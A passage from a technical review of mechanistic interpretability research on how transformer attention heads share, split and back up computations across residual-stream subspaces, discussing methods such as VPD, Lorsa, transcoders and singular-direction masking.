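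*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of heads that write into a shared subspace. It examines five heads that write position information into a 768-dimensional stream. The positional part of each head's output is almost entirely two-dimensional. On a scale where 1 means identical planes, the planes of heads 1.2 and 1.10 overlap by 0.61, against 0.004 for random planes. About position, 85% of the variance in what head 1.10 writes lies in the plane of head 1.2. Deleting the position subspace from the five heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as control deletions did. This is good evidence that two heads can share a narrow subspace, although the strong overlap applies to heads that attend to actual tokens, while others in the group attend to the marker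 at the start of the text.

### A bridge between previous-token and induction heads

Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for a wider one. They proposed that previous-token heads write into a common "bridge" subspace $\mathcal V$, from which the induction heads compute their keys. In the ideal case, every previous-token head $j$ and every induction head $k$ would satisfy

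$$\mathcal V=\mathrm{span}\left(W_{OV}^{(j)}\right)=\mathrm{span}\left((W_{QK}^{(k)})^{\top}\right)$$

They tested a looser version of this in ten models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B. After selecting up to ten heads of each type, they gave each model a block of random tokens three times in a row and measured how well it predicted the third copy.

In the first experiment, they shuffled the QK matrices among the induction heads, so that each head kept its own OV matrix but used another induction head's QK matrix. The correct tokens became only slightly less probable. Replacing the same matrices with QK matrices from randomly chosen other heads reduced the probabilities much more. Similarly, shuffling the OV matrices among previous-token heads reduced the probabilities much less than replacing them with OV matrices from randomly chosen other heads.

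For the second experiment, they estimated the bridge by stacking the QK matrices of the induction heads and taking the strongest singular directions on the key side. They used 50 directions in GPT-2 Small and about 5% of the stream's width in the other models, such as 200 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, they edited a quarter of all the heads in two ways:

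$$\text{keep: } W_{QK}\to W_{QK}VV^{\top},\qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK}\to W_{QK}\left(I-VV^{\top}\right)$$

Keeping only the bridge reduced accuracy mildly, while removing it reduced accuracy severely. The results were similar for IOI, copying words in capitals, and learning categories from examples in the prompt.

The "keep" result is more informative than the removal result, because removing a head's strongest directions would probably harm it whether or not other heads used them. The ten induction heads selected in GPT-2 Small could together read from up to 640 different dimensions, but 50 were nearly enough for the 36 heads that Song and colleagues edited. The subspace's 50 dimensions also help explain why Merullo and colleagues found no single direction that stood out.

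The selection of heads probably makes sharing look more general than it is. Song and colleagues kept the pairs of heads whose OV and QK matrices already matched well, which would exclude a previous-token head that used a different subspace. The architecture also forces some sharing. In Llama-3-8B, four of the ten selected induction heads are adjacent heads in layer 5 with the same key weights, so their keys have to read from the same subspace. In GPT-2, each head has its own key weights, so its results are better evidence that training produces sharing.

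In contrast, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds that the previous-token heads it examines read from different subspaces and largely write to different ones too. The two findings are compatible if some previous-token heads provide input to induction heads while others serve different purposes. If so, "previous-token head" is too broad a label for deciding which heads to merge.

### Different heads doing the same job

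Two circuits in one model can also use different heads for the same step. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts that first describe the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions that change them. A text might begin "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", continue with "Put the watch into Box 1", and end "Box 1 contains the". Both "peach" and "watch" are correct, but "peach" comes from the description and "watch" from the instruction.

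The researchers traced the heads behind each answer in CodeLlama-13B, an open Meta model trained on code, and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Job | Heads in description circuit | Heads in "put" circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the last token, attend to the object and raise its score | 45 | 37 | Substantial |
| B | At the last token, tell group A where the object is | 26 | 20 | Substantial |
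| C | At the final box number, pass the object's position to group B | 25 | 40 | Little |
| D | At the earlier box number, tie the object to the box | 10 | 21 | Little |

They then swapped one group at a time between the circuits, replacing all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs. After each swap, they checked whether the correct object was still among the model's two most likely next tokens. Swapping group D gave the highest accuracy of the four, even though the two circuits share few group D heads. The replacement heads must have supplied something that the rest of the original circuit could read, which suggests a shared subspace. The strength of this evidence depends on how much accuracy would fall if group D were missing.

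Tang and colleagues tested for a shared subspace directly, but at a different step. They selected a small set of principal components of the stream at the last token that was enough to transfer the position of the described object. Patching the same set transferred the position of the "put" object equally well, and the set selected for the "put" object worked equally well for the described object. The two sets overlapped heavily between about layers 15 and 25. However, this information passes from group B to group A, where the circuits already have many heads in common. The best evidence that different heads do one job therefore concerns a different link from the best evidence for a common subspace.

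In Gemma-2-2B, swaps worked for every group except C, whose heads seemed to favour the object of their own circuit. Neither model did the full task well. CodeLlama listed everything in the box in about 19% of cases, so Tang and colleagues traced the circuits on examples where its first answer was correct.

### Backup heads

A merged connection can hide the backup name movers, which compensate when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers, the most active heads, reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because the eight backup name movers raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

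Backups can be hard to find in a model that is working normally. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the intact model. Their solution is to measure a head twice. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in the output when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ the change when it is removed after a set of heads $S$ has gone. The score for $u$ is

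$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E\left(\delta_{u|S}\right)-\mathcal E\left(\delta_u\right)$$

where $\mathcal E$ measures the size of the change. With the three name movers as $S$, a known backup outscored another head 94% of the time. The best standard measure on the intact model managed 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the backups' outputs at their normal values after that loss reduced the lead by a further 0.57 logits.

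Some of the apparent repair comes from normalisation, but the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed. The method is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. Its ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Larger models may have a lot of spare capacity too. When Song and colleagues disabled the 150 highest-ranked induction heads in Llama-3-70B, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 89% to 86%. Disabling the top 200 reduced it to 60%, while disabling 200 random heads left it at 88%. Backup heads could explain why the large drop came only after the first 150, but so could a ranking that put less important heads first.

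A behaviour can also survive the loss of a head because something that opposed the behaviour weakens. The effect of GPT-2's negative name movers, for example, shrinks when the name movers are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition is already present in the intact model. In its IOI experiments, all seven heads that responded as predicted were "counterweights" of this kind. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the text, the net response of the backup heads grew and the suppression of copying fell almost to zero.

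A connection's total hides this opposition, as it hid the cancelling blocks in the earlier three-head example. An edge from the main heads to their backups would not necessarily capture the repair either. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the backups' inputs did not reproduce the response to removing the heads themselves.

### Listing the heads behind a connection

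A subspace circuit can label each connection with the heads that carry it. The heads that write to the subspace can be identified because the residual stream is a sum of their outputs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives a way to find the heads that read from it, by projecting each head's query weights onto the subspace and ranking the heads by how much of the weights remains. A backup head's weights can be inspected even while it is dormant, so this list can include heads that currently contribute nothing.

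Some edits may not require the list of heads. Deleting a subspace from the stream blocks every head that depends on it, including backups nobody has found, which disabling heads one by one could miss. But other behaviours may use the same subspace, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found that deleting two shared dimensions damaged much more than copying.

Knowing the heads' names and current contributions is not enough to predict what happens when particular heads fail. If we assumed that the backup name movers would still contribute 0.57 logits after the name movers were lost, we would overestimate the damage, because the backups' contribution would rise to 1.68. Eleven heads have 2,048 possible combinations of working and disabled heads, and each combination could have its own set of contributions. Gong and colleagues keep the problem manageable by considering one specified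 failure at a time. A subspace circuit could do the same by including a short list of backups for each failure its user cares about.

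## One attention rule spread over several heads

Heads can share a rule about where to attend even if they copy different things from the tokens they attend to. Comparing whole QK matrices easily misses such a rule, because each matrix combines many comparisons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire and the MATS research programme, presents a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which looks for shared rules by splitting the weights of all the heads in a layer together. The researchers applied it to their own small language model, which has 67 million parameters, four layers of six heads each, and a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 Small.

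### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of parameter subcomponents, rank-one pieces of which the model needs only a few at any one token:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent responds to a single input direction, $v_c$, and writes along a single output direction, $u_c$. Unlike the terms of an SVD, subcomponents need not be orthogonal, and their number can exceed the matrix's rank. They sum to the original matrix except for a remainder, which training keeps small.

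To find out which pieces a token needs, the researchers trained a second network to give every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that one could remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$:

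$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c\,v_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

The loss penalises any change this causes in the model's predictions. Other terms penalise high importance values, especially for subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

Some of the masks are random, while an optimiser chooses others adversarially, to do as much damage as possible. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unimportant pieces at once could overlook them. VPD counts both as important because removing only one changes the output. But if either of two subcomponents is enough by itself, VPD can mark one as important and the other as unnecessary, so a description based on VPD may leave out backups.

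The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were important at an average token. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. Masks optimised to do the most harm had a much larger effect. After 20 steps of optimisation, they moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Still, some of the subcomponents classified as unnecessary by VPD matter in combination.

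### A shared rule for attending to recent tokens

The query weights of a layer's six heads, stacked on top of one another, form one large matrix, and so do the key weights. VPD splits each stack as a whole. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction $v_c$ for all the heads, while its output $u_c$ consists of six slices, one per head. Writing $u_c^h$ for the slice that belongs to head $h$, and multiplying query and key weights together, gives

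$$W^h_{QK}(\tau)=\sum_{c,\,c'}\left(u_c^{h\top}R_\tau\,u_{c'}^{h}\right)v_c\,v_{c'}^{\top}$$

Here $c$ indexes the query subcomponents and $c'$ the key subcomponents. The matrix $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. Many recent models, including this one, encode position in such rotations instead of adding it to the residual stream.

Each term is a rule that compares one direction at the attending token with one direction at the token that might receive attention. The directions are the same for every head, and only the rule's strength, the number in brackets, depends on the head and the distance. A term is therefore a QK connection between two one-dimensional subspaces, which several heads may use. Layer 1 uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs.

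Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%, and each has more weight than any other subcomponent of its type. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in head 1.1, which attends mainly to the previous token, and in other heads of the layer.

The researchers first removed query subcomponent 316, which greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to average attention. Then, in individual prompts, they subtracted only the contribution that 316 and key subcomponent 329 make together to the attention scores. This destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The second test is more specific to this pair, because 316 also interacts with other key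 subcomponents.

This is good evidence that several heads use one rule, but the rule is unusually simple. Two subcomponents that are important at nearly every token carry little information about the text, and their contribution to the score depends mostly on distance. They seem to provide a shared default, "prefer nearby tokens", with the rotation supplying the position information. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, so the same behaviour there would probably require comparing subspaces that encode position, and heads might not share it in the same way.

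A second rule depends more on the text. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", and it is important on 16% of tokens. Together with query subcomponent 316, it makes nearly every head in the layer attend to earlier boundaries in the text. The distance varies by head. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 to those a few tokens back, and head 1.2 only weakly to very recent ones. In head 1.1, the pair mainly makes a boundary token attend more to itself.

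Stating the rule "attend to an earlier boundary" once for the whole layer would be shorter than describing six heads, but we would still have to give each head's range. The differences in range also prevent us from merging the heads' OV circuits, because heads that attend at different distances copy from different tokens.

Other rules are mostly confined to one or two heads. Query subcomponent 308, for verbs such as "is" and "be", has most of its weight in head 1.3, some in head 1.5 and hardly any elsewhere. It interacts with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", so both detect phrases such as "it is". Largely the same value subcomponents tend to be important alongside each. These two rules repeat each other within the same heads, so describing rules instead of heads has not removed the repetition.

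### The same rule with different content

The heads that attend to recent tokens in this model seem to copy largely different information. To test this, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from, and separately the subspaces they write to. They gave more weight to directions along which activations vary more, and used random matrices with the same weighting as a baseline. They included every head in layer 1 except 1.4, which takes little part in attending to recent tokens.

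The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less. Head 1.1 overlapped with heads 1.0 and 1.2 at about the random level, and much less with the others. The researchers describe this as "very limited, but nonzero, redundancy". The subspaces the heads write to were also mostly different, though they overlapped slightly more than random ones.

The researchers suggest that the heads may divide the work so that the layer can read more than a single head could. This is plausible because each head copies through a bottleneck of 128 dimensions, a sixth of the residual stream's 768, so six heads with no overlap could copy the whole vector. Layer 1 also uses 226 value subcomponents, compared with 15 for queries and 48 for keys. If the suggestion is right, heads with near-identical attention maps duplicate each other only in where they attend. Replacing them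 with one subspace connection would then correctly describe their QK side but not their OV side, where each head carries different content.

The researchers call the evidence weak, and it has two further limits. Even random subspaces of this size overlap by a sixth on average, measured in squared length, so some duplication of content could remain. The comparison also includes everything the heads do, and even head 1.1 gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The researchers tried to narrow the comparison to tokens where key subcomponent 329 is important, but it is important on nearly all tokens.

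The boundary rule allows a narrower comparison, because key subcomponent 119 is important on far fewer tokens. The result was similar. The heads did not read from very similar subspaces, but they wrote to subspaces somewhat more alike than random ones. Different heads could therefore be writing different information about the same boundary to a shared subspace.

### How much of the sharing comes from the method

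VPD splits the matrix that stacks all six heads, so a subcomponent belongs to every head unless its slice for some head is zero. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have some weight in every head, but the researchers treat this as only weak evidence that the heads compute anything together. The loss also favours sharing, because one subcomponent that six heads use at the same token adds to the importance penalty once, while six separate subcomponents would add to it six times.

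However, a single VPD subcomponent can represent the queries of several heads only if those heads read a common direction. If one head's queries read along $v_1$ and another's along $v_2$, and the two directions are not parallel, the stacked matrix has rank two and no single subcomponent can represent both. So if subcomponent 316 really produces the attention to recent tokens in several heads, those heads read a common direction. The finding would be more informative if that direction were present only occasionally, because any head that needs a constant signal can use a direction present at nearly every token, whether or not it has anything else in common with the other heads.

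A fairer test would be to split each head separately and then compare the directions. The rule for verbs is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that VPD can put nearly all of a subcomponent's weight into two heads.

### Attention superposition

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that an attention layer consists of many small "attention units", each of which moves one kind of information between certain pairs of tokens. Under this hypothesis, the layer has more units than heads, so one unit may be spread over several heads and one head may contain parts of several units. They call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features. The Goodfire researchers use the term "attention head superposition" only for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads involved.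 A computation can also be spread over several heads when there are enough heads for each computation to have its own.

Toy models show how spreading could arise. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses an earlier example in which one head contributes to several predictions and a second head cancels that contribution unless a particular token is present. Each head in that example has its own task, so the example may show a complex rule built from simpler ones rather than one rule spread over two heads. The paper argues that real spreading occurs when the right prediction depends nonlinearly on several earlier tokens. Another constructed case, cited by He and colleagues, has two heads that contain five attention units.

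To look for such units in language models, He and colleagues trained a replacement for the attention layer, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). It has hundreds of times as many heads as the original layer, but each of them, here called a unit, reads one direction and writes one direction. A unit $k$ at position $i$ has a strength $z_i^k$, and only the strongest units contribute to the output:

$$z_i^k=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^k\left(w_k^{\top}x_j\right),\qquad \hat y_i=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_i^k\,o_k$$

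Each unit reads along the direction $w_k$, writes along the direction $o_k$, and has its own attention pattern $A^k$. Training adjusts all of these to bring $\hat y_i$ as close as possible to the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, with 128 active.

Many of the units have narrow functions. One in Pythia predicts "you" after a word such as "thank" or "with" if the two words occurred together earlier in the text. It draws almost equally on two induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama, six units fetch the numbers in "36+62=". For the first number, one unit responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. A later version published at ICLR under the same title (He,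 Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds induction units that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

In Pythia, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributed to each unit, then found the smallest number of heads that together supplied more than 90% of a unit.

| Heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
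| More than three | About an eighth |

The proportions showed no clear trend from layer to layer. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches only the last two rows. The detailed count gives about 50%.

The 90% threshold is strict. A unit that gets 88% of its strength from one head and 3% from another counts as spread over two heads, though little would be lost by assigning it to the first. So the count is evidence that many units involve several heads, but not that half of them are split evenly between heads, as the unit for "you" is.

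Lorsa also has fewer separate attention patterns than units. Performance fell badly when He and colleagues gave each unit its own small query and key matrices, so groups of units share a full-sized pair. In Pythia, 64 units share each pair, which leaves 96 separate QK matrices per layer. They note that such a group closely resembles an ordinary head with a limit on how many of its output directions are active at once. Lorsa is therefore better at separating the information heads move than the rules that determine where they attend.

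Even so, with Lorsa, units that span several heads are usable in practice. GPT-4o described Lorsa units and sparse-autoencoder features, then used the descriptions to predict their activity. Its predictions were better for the Lorsa units in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about equally good in 15. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses Lorsa units instead of heads as nodes in circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

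### Do descriptions need units that span heads?

That units can draw on several heads does not mean a description is worse without such units. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested this at Anthropic with multitoken transcoders. These networks imitate an attention layer by using features that move from one token to another. A feature $f$ does not compute an attention pattern of its own but uses a fixed mixture of the patterns of the model's heads:

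$$A^f_{ij}=\sum_h \ell^f_h\,A^h_{ij}$$

The numbers $\ell^f_h$, called head loadings, measure how much the feature relies on each head. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features on a model with 18 layers, and trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often produced attention between tokens with no apparent relation.

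This is the most direct support so far for the idea that units spanning heads give a shorter account. Jermyn and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and call it a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. Part of the advantage may come from the flexibility of a mixture. Loadings can be negative, so some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do. Such a feature describes the sum of the heads accurately, but it may not function as a unit in the model.

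A comparison by He and colleagues suggests a smaller advantage. Lorsa left 11.2% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it could learn its own query and key weights, starting from those of the original heads. It left 12.4% unexplained when it had to keep the original weights, so that every unit followed the pattern of one head. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding of Jermyn and colleagues. They measured how many extra features it takes to reach the same error, and removing even a small difference in error can take many extra features.

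Jermyn and colleagues also found groups of induction features with nearly identical head loadings. Features in a group share an attention pattern, so they can differ only in what they move. This resembles the result for recent tokens in the Goodfire model, where one rule applied to several kinds of content. Group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of separate types for narrow and broad messages. So if a subspace circuit assigned each attention rule one block of the stream, the block would have no natural size.

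An attention rule may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. If heads in both layers do one job, defining connections layer by layer counts that job twice. But a joint autoencoder would need somewhat fewer active features in any case, because the residual stream carries much of the same information to both layers, and the joint autoencoder has to encode that information only once.

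### Shared rules between features

None of these transcoders explains why heads attend where they do, since they take the attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model much larger than the others in this section. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. Apart from bias and error terms, a head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of features:

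$$x_i^{\top}W^h_{QK}\,x_j\approx\sum_{f,g}a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;d_f^{\top}W^h_{QK}\,d_g$$

where $a_f(i)$ is the strength of feature $f$ at token $i$ and $d_f$ is its direction. The formula resembles the one for pairs of subcomponents, but here the directions come from activations, without any reference to heads. The method therefore doesn't favour sharing between heads in the way that VPD does.

Several heads still followed the same rule. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". As a first step, heads copy information about the first "Aunt" to the token "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found many links between features that carried this information, nearly all of them through the same small set of heads. In all of those heads, most of the attention score was explained by the same interaction between features for first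 names at the attending token and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the attended token.

Sharing a rule across heads also affected the interventions. In the second step, at the last "Aunt", heads attend back to "Sally" partly because a feature at "Sally" marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature only from the input that selected heads used to compute their attention patterns. They had to remove it for roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads before Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" to compensate, much as GPT-2's backup name movers do.

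Heads can also make the same comparison with opposite signs. When Haiku is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it relies partly on "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits the object, and "discordance" heads, which do so when it doesn't. The interaction between yellow and banana raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and red has the reverse effect. The concordance heads then write a signal for a plausible property, and the discordance heads write one for a mismatch. A subspace circuit with one edge for "compare the colour with the object" would have to record the sign in each head. Otherwise, it would combine two mechanisms that push the answer in opposite directions.

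### Known computations in orthogonal subspaces

Nobody knows which computations the heads in a language model are supposed to perform, so a head that looks confusing may reflect a poor choice of units. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by a process with several independent hidden parts, or factors. To predict the next token, a model has to keep an estimate of every factor and update each one separately. The correct updates can be derived from the process. The trained models represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.

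In some such models, each factor has its own heads. In others, several heads combine to update one factor, or one head contributes to several factors. The correct update determines only the total that the heads add to each subspace, so each head's contribution can vary.

For example, suppose two earlier tokens provide evidence about two factors, $a$ and $b$. The correct update weights the tokens 0.8 and 0.2 for $a$, and 0.4 and 0.6 for $b$. Two heads can produce these totals in either of the following ways.

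| Arrangement | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Attends 0.8 and 0.2; updates only $a$ | Attends 0.4 and 0.6; updates only $b$ |
| Mixed | Attends only to the first token; updates $a$ with strength 0.8 and $b$ with 0.4 | Attends only to the second token; updates $a$ with strength 0.2 and $b$ with 0.6 |

The mixed heads' attention maps match neither update, although the layer's output is exactly right. To recover the update in such cases, the study introduces effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the heads' attention with what their OV matrices do in one subspace. The idea is easiest to write down if all the heads transform the content of subspace $s$ in the same way, apart from a factor $\beta^h_s$ for each head. The number for tokens $i$ and $j$ is then

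$$E^{(s)}_{ij}=\sum_h \beta^h_s\,A^h_{ij}$$

In both arrangements, the formula gives 0.8 and 0.2 for factor $a$, and 0.4 and 0.6 for factor $b$. It has the same form as the mixtures in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoders, but here one can check the result against an update known in advance.

The arrangement a model learns depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the process's spectrum (the eigenvalues that govern how the hidden state changes). Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention performs a partial form of Bayesian updating, in parallel over all the earlier tokens. According to the *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025), attention divides this updating according to the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the process. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, a token's influence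 halves at each step, and with −0.5 it also changes sign. Attention weights are never negative, so one head with a fixed OV matrix cannot produce alternating signs, but two heads can if one attends at even distances and the other, whose OV matrix has the opposite sign, attends at odd distances.

The study strongly supports using subspaces to describe what heads do together, since the subspace totals match the theory even when single heads are unintelligible. It also means that clean, orthogonal subspaces are little evidence of how the heads divide the work. Heads sometimes share or split the work, but they also sometimes specialise, in which case a graph of subspaces and a graph of heads would have much the same structure.

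Language models probably have less freedom to spread a rule over several heads than the example suggests. As in the earlier example with three heads, the two arrangements are equivalent only if the attention weights stay fixed and no head is removed. If the weights change with the text, the heads must together produce the right total on every text, which is much harder unless their attention patterns change together.

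## One head carrying several connections

Splitting is the reverse of sharing, and means that one head carries several subspace connections. An OV matrix can hold more than one connection, but a trained head may not use it that way. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions by dividing the model's components into singular directions and learning which directions a task requires.

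### Learning which directions matter

Their method has four steps:

1. It adds an entry that always equals 1 to each input vector and moves the biases into the weight matrices, so that each operation becomes a single matrix multiplication.
2. SVD splits each head's QK and OV matrices, and each MLP's input and output matrices, into singular directions. A QK matrix has 64 of them and an OV matrix has 65, because the bias adds one.
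3. Each direction $k$ receives a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the mask mixes the activation $x$ from an ordinary prompt with the activation $\tilde x$ from a prompt altered just enough to have a different answer:

$$\hat y=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k\,v_k^{\top}\left(m_k\,x+(1-m_k)\,\tilde x\right)$$

4. With the model's weights fixed, training lowers the masks as far as it can while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

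Here $v_k$ is the direction the matrix reads, $u_k$ is the direction it writes, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength. In the QK matrices, the mask only weakens a direction, because mixing in the altered prompt would put two sets of comparisons into one softmax. A misleading match from the altered prompt could then make a useful direction look unimportant.

Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to IOI, the task of completing years, and a pronoun task with sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". They counted a direction as kept if its mask ended above 0.01.

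| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from the full model | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Years | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |

The match is good for pronouns and fair for IOI. For years, many endings are valid and the masked model may produce a different one, so the low exact match is less serious than it looks. Ahmad and colleagues report that the kept directions reproduce the model better than the strongest directions or random ones. Most of the heads in the 2022 IOI circuit had high masks along only a few directions.

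A head therefore seems to use a small part of its capacity for any one task. Other tasks may use the rest, or the head may have only one function and a lot of idle capacity. Training also adjusts all the masks together, so it finds a set of directions that is sufficient as a whole but doesn't show what each direction does.

### Three directions in a name mover

Ahmad and colleagues examined head 9.6, one of the three name movers, and assigned functions to three directions of its QK matrix.

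| Direction | Mask | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detect the start of the text | The first token scores 20 to 25 times as high as later ones |
| 7 | 0.64 | Separate names from actions | Names average +3.52, and words such as "went" and "gave" average −4.44 |
| 28 | 0.97 | Mark names, especially new ones | "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second; "of" scores 0.15 |

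Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But all three directions belong to the QK matrix, so their scores add up before the softmax and produce a single attention pattern. Each direction affects how much the head attends to a token, but none is a separate channel for information.

Directions 7 and 28 may not be separate reasons, since both favour names. Direction 28 is also less selective than its label suggests, because the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin". Direction 1 does something different, but many heads put unneeded attention on the first token. All three directions could fairly be described as "attend to names, and otherwise to the first token", which is close to what "name mover" already meant.

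The evidence is also indirect. It consists of the mask values and the tokens that score highly. Ahmad and colleagues did not delete the three directions one at a time to see what changed.

Head 9.9 is somewhat better evidence that one head can carry several connections. One of its directions favours names that appear early, while another scores repeated names 2.31 points lower than first mentions, which resembles the effect of the S-inhibition heads. These could be two attention rules with different inputs. One proposed function of head 10.0 is to favour the correct name, but the direction linked to that function does so in only 54% to 59% of cases, which is barely better than chance if the comparison is with the other name.

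### Directions that write pronouns

The pronoun task provides better candidates for splitting, because Ahmad and colleagues examined OV matrices for that task. They multiplied each direction that a head writes by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the direction makes more likely. In head 9.7, one direction favours "he" and "his", and another favours "they" and "their". Both directions have a mask of 1.00. A subspace circuit could reasonably list them as two connections.

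In head 10.9, by contrast, two directions favour "she" and "her", with masks of 1.00 and 0.82, so listing both as connections would repeat one function. The strongest direction in head 11.7 also favours "her" and "herself", but it is about as active in sentences about men (0.755) as in sentences about women (0.774). Its mask fell almost to zero, so what a direction writes is not enough to show that a task depends on it.

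To test for a causal effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity along the gender directions with the average from sentences about the other gender. They also tried amplifying the change by multiplying the singular values.

| Amplification | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 times | 100% | 67% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

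The paper describes the interventions as flipping the pronoun "with perfect accuracy", but this is true only with amplification. A strong enough push towards any token will make a model predict it. Without amplification, the directions account for most "he" answers but few "she" answers.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether one head has separate functions. Ahmad and colleagues changed directions from several heads at once and added the change to the last residual stream vector, after all the heads had finished. They did not report whether altering the "he" direction of head 9.7 left its "they" direction working.

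### Heads as channels with several gates

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for several functions in a much larger set of heads. They treat a head as a channel with gates. For one token to receive information from another, the pair first has to match along at least one QK direction, with the receiving token fitting its query side and the sending token its key side. The sending token also has to contain something that the OV matrix reads. If $x$ is the sending token's vector, the length of what the head can write, before attention scales it, is

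$$\left\lVert W_{OV}\,x\right\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k\sigma_k^2\left(v_k^{\top}x\right)^2}$$

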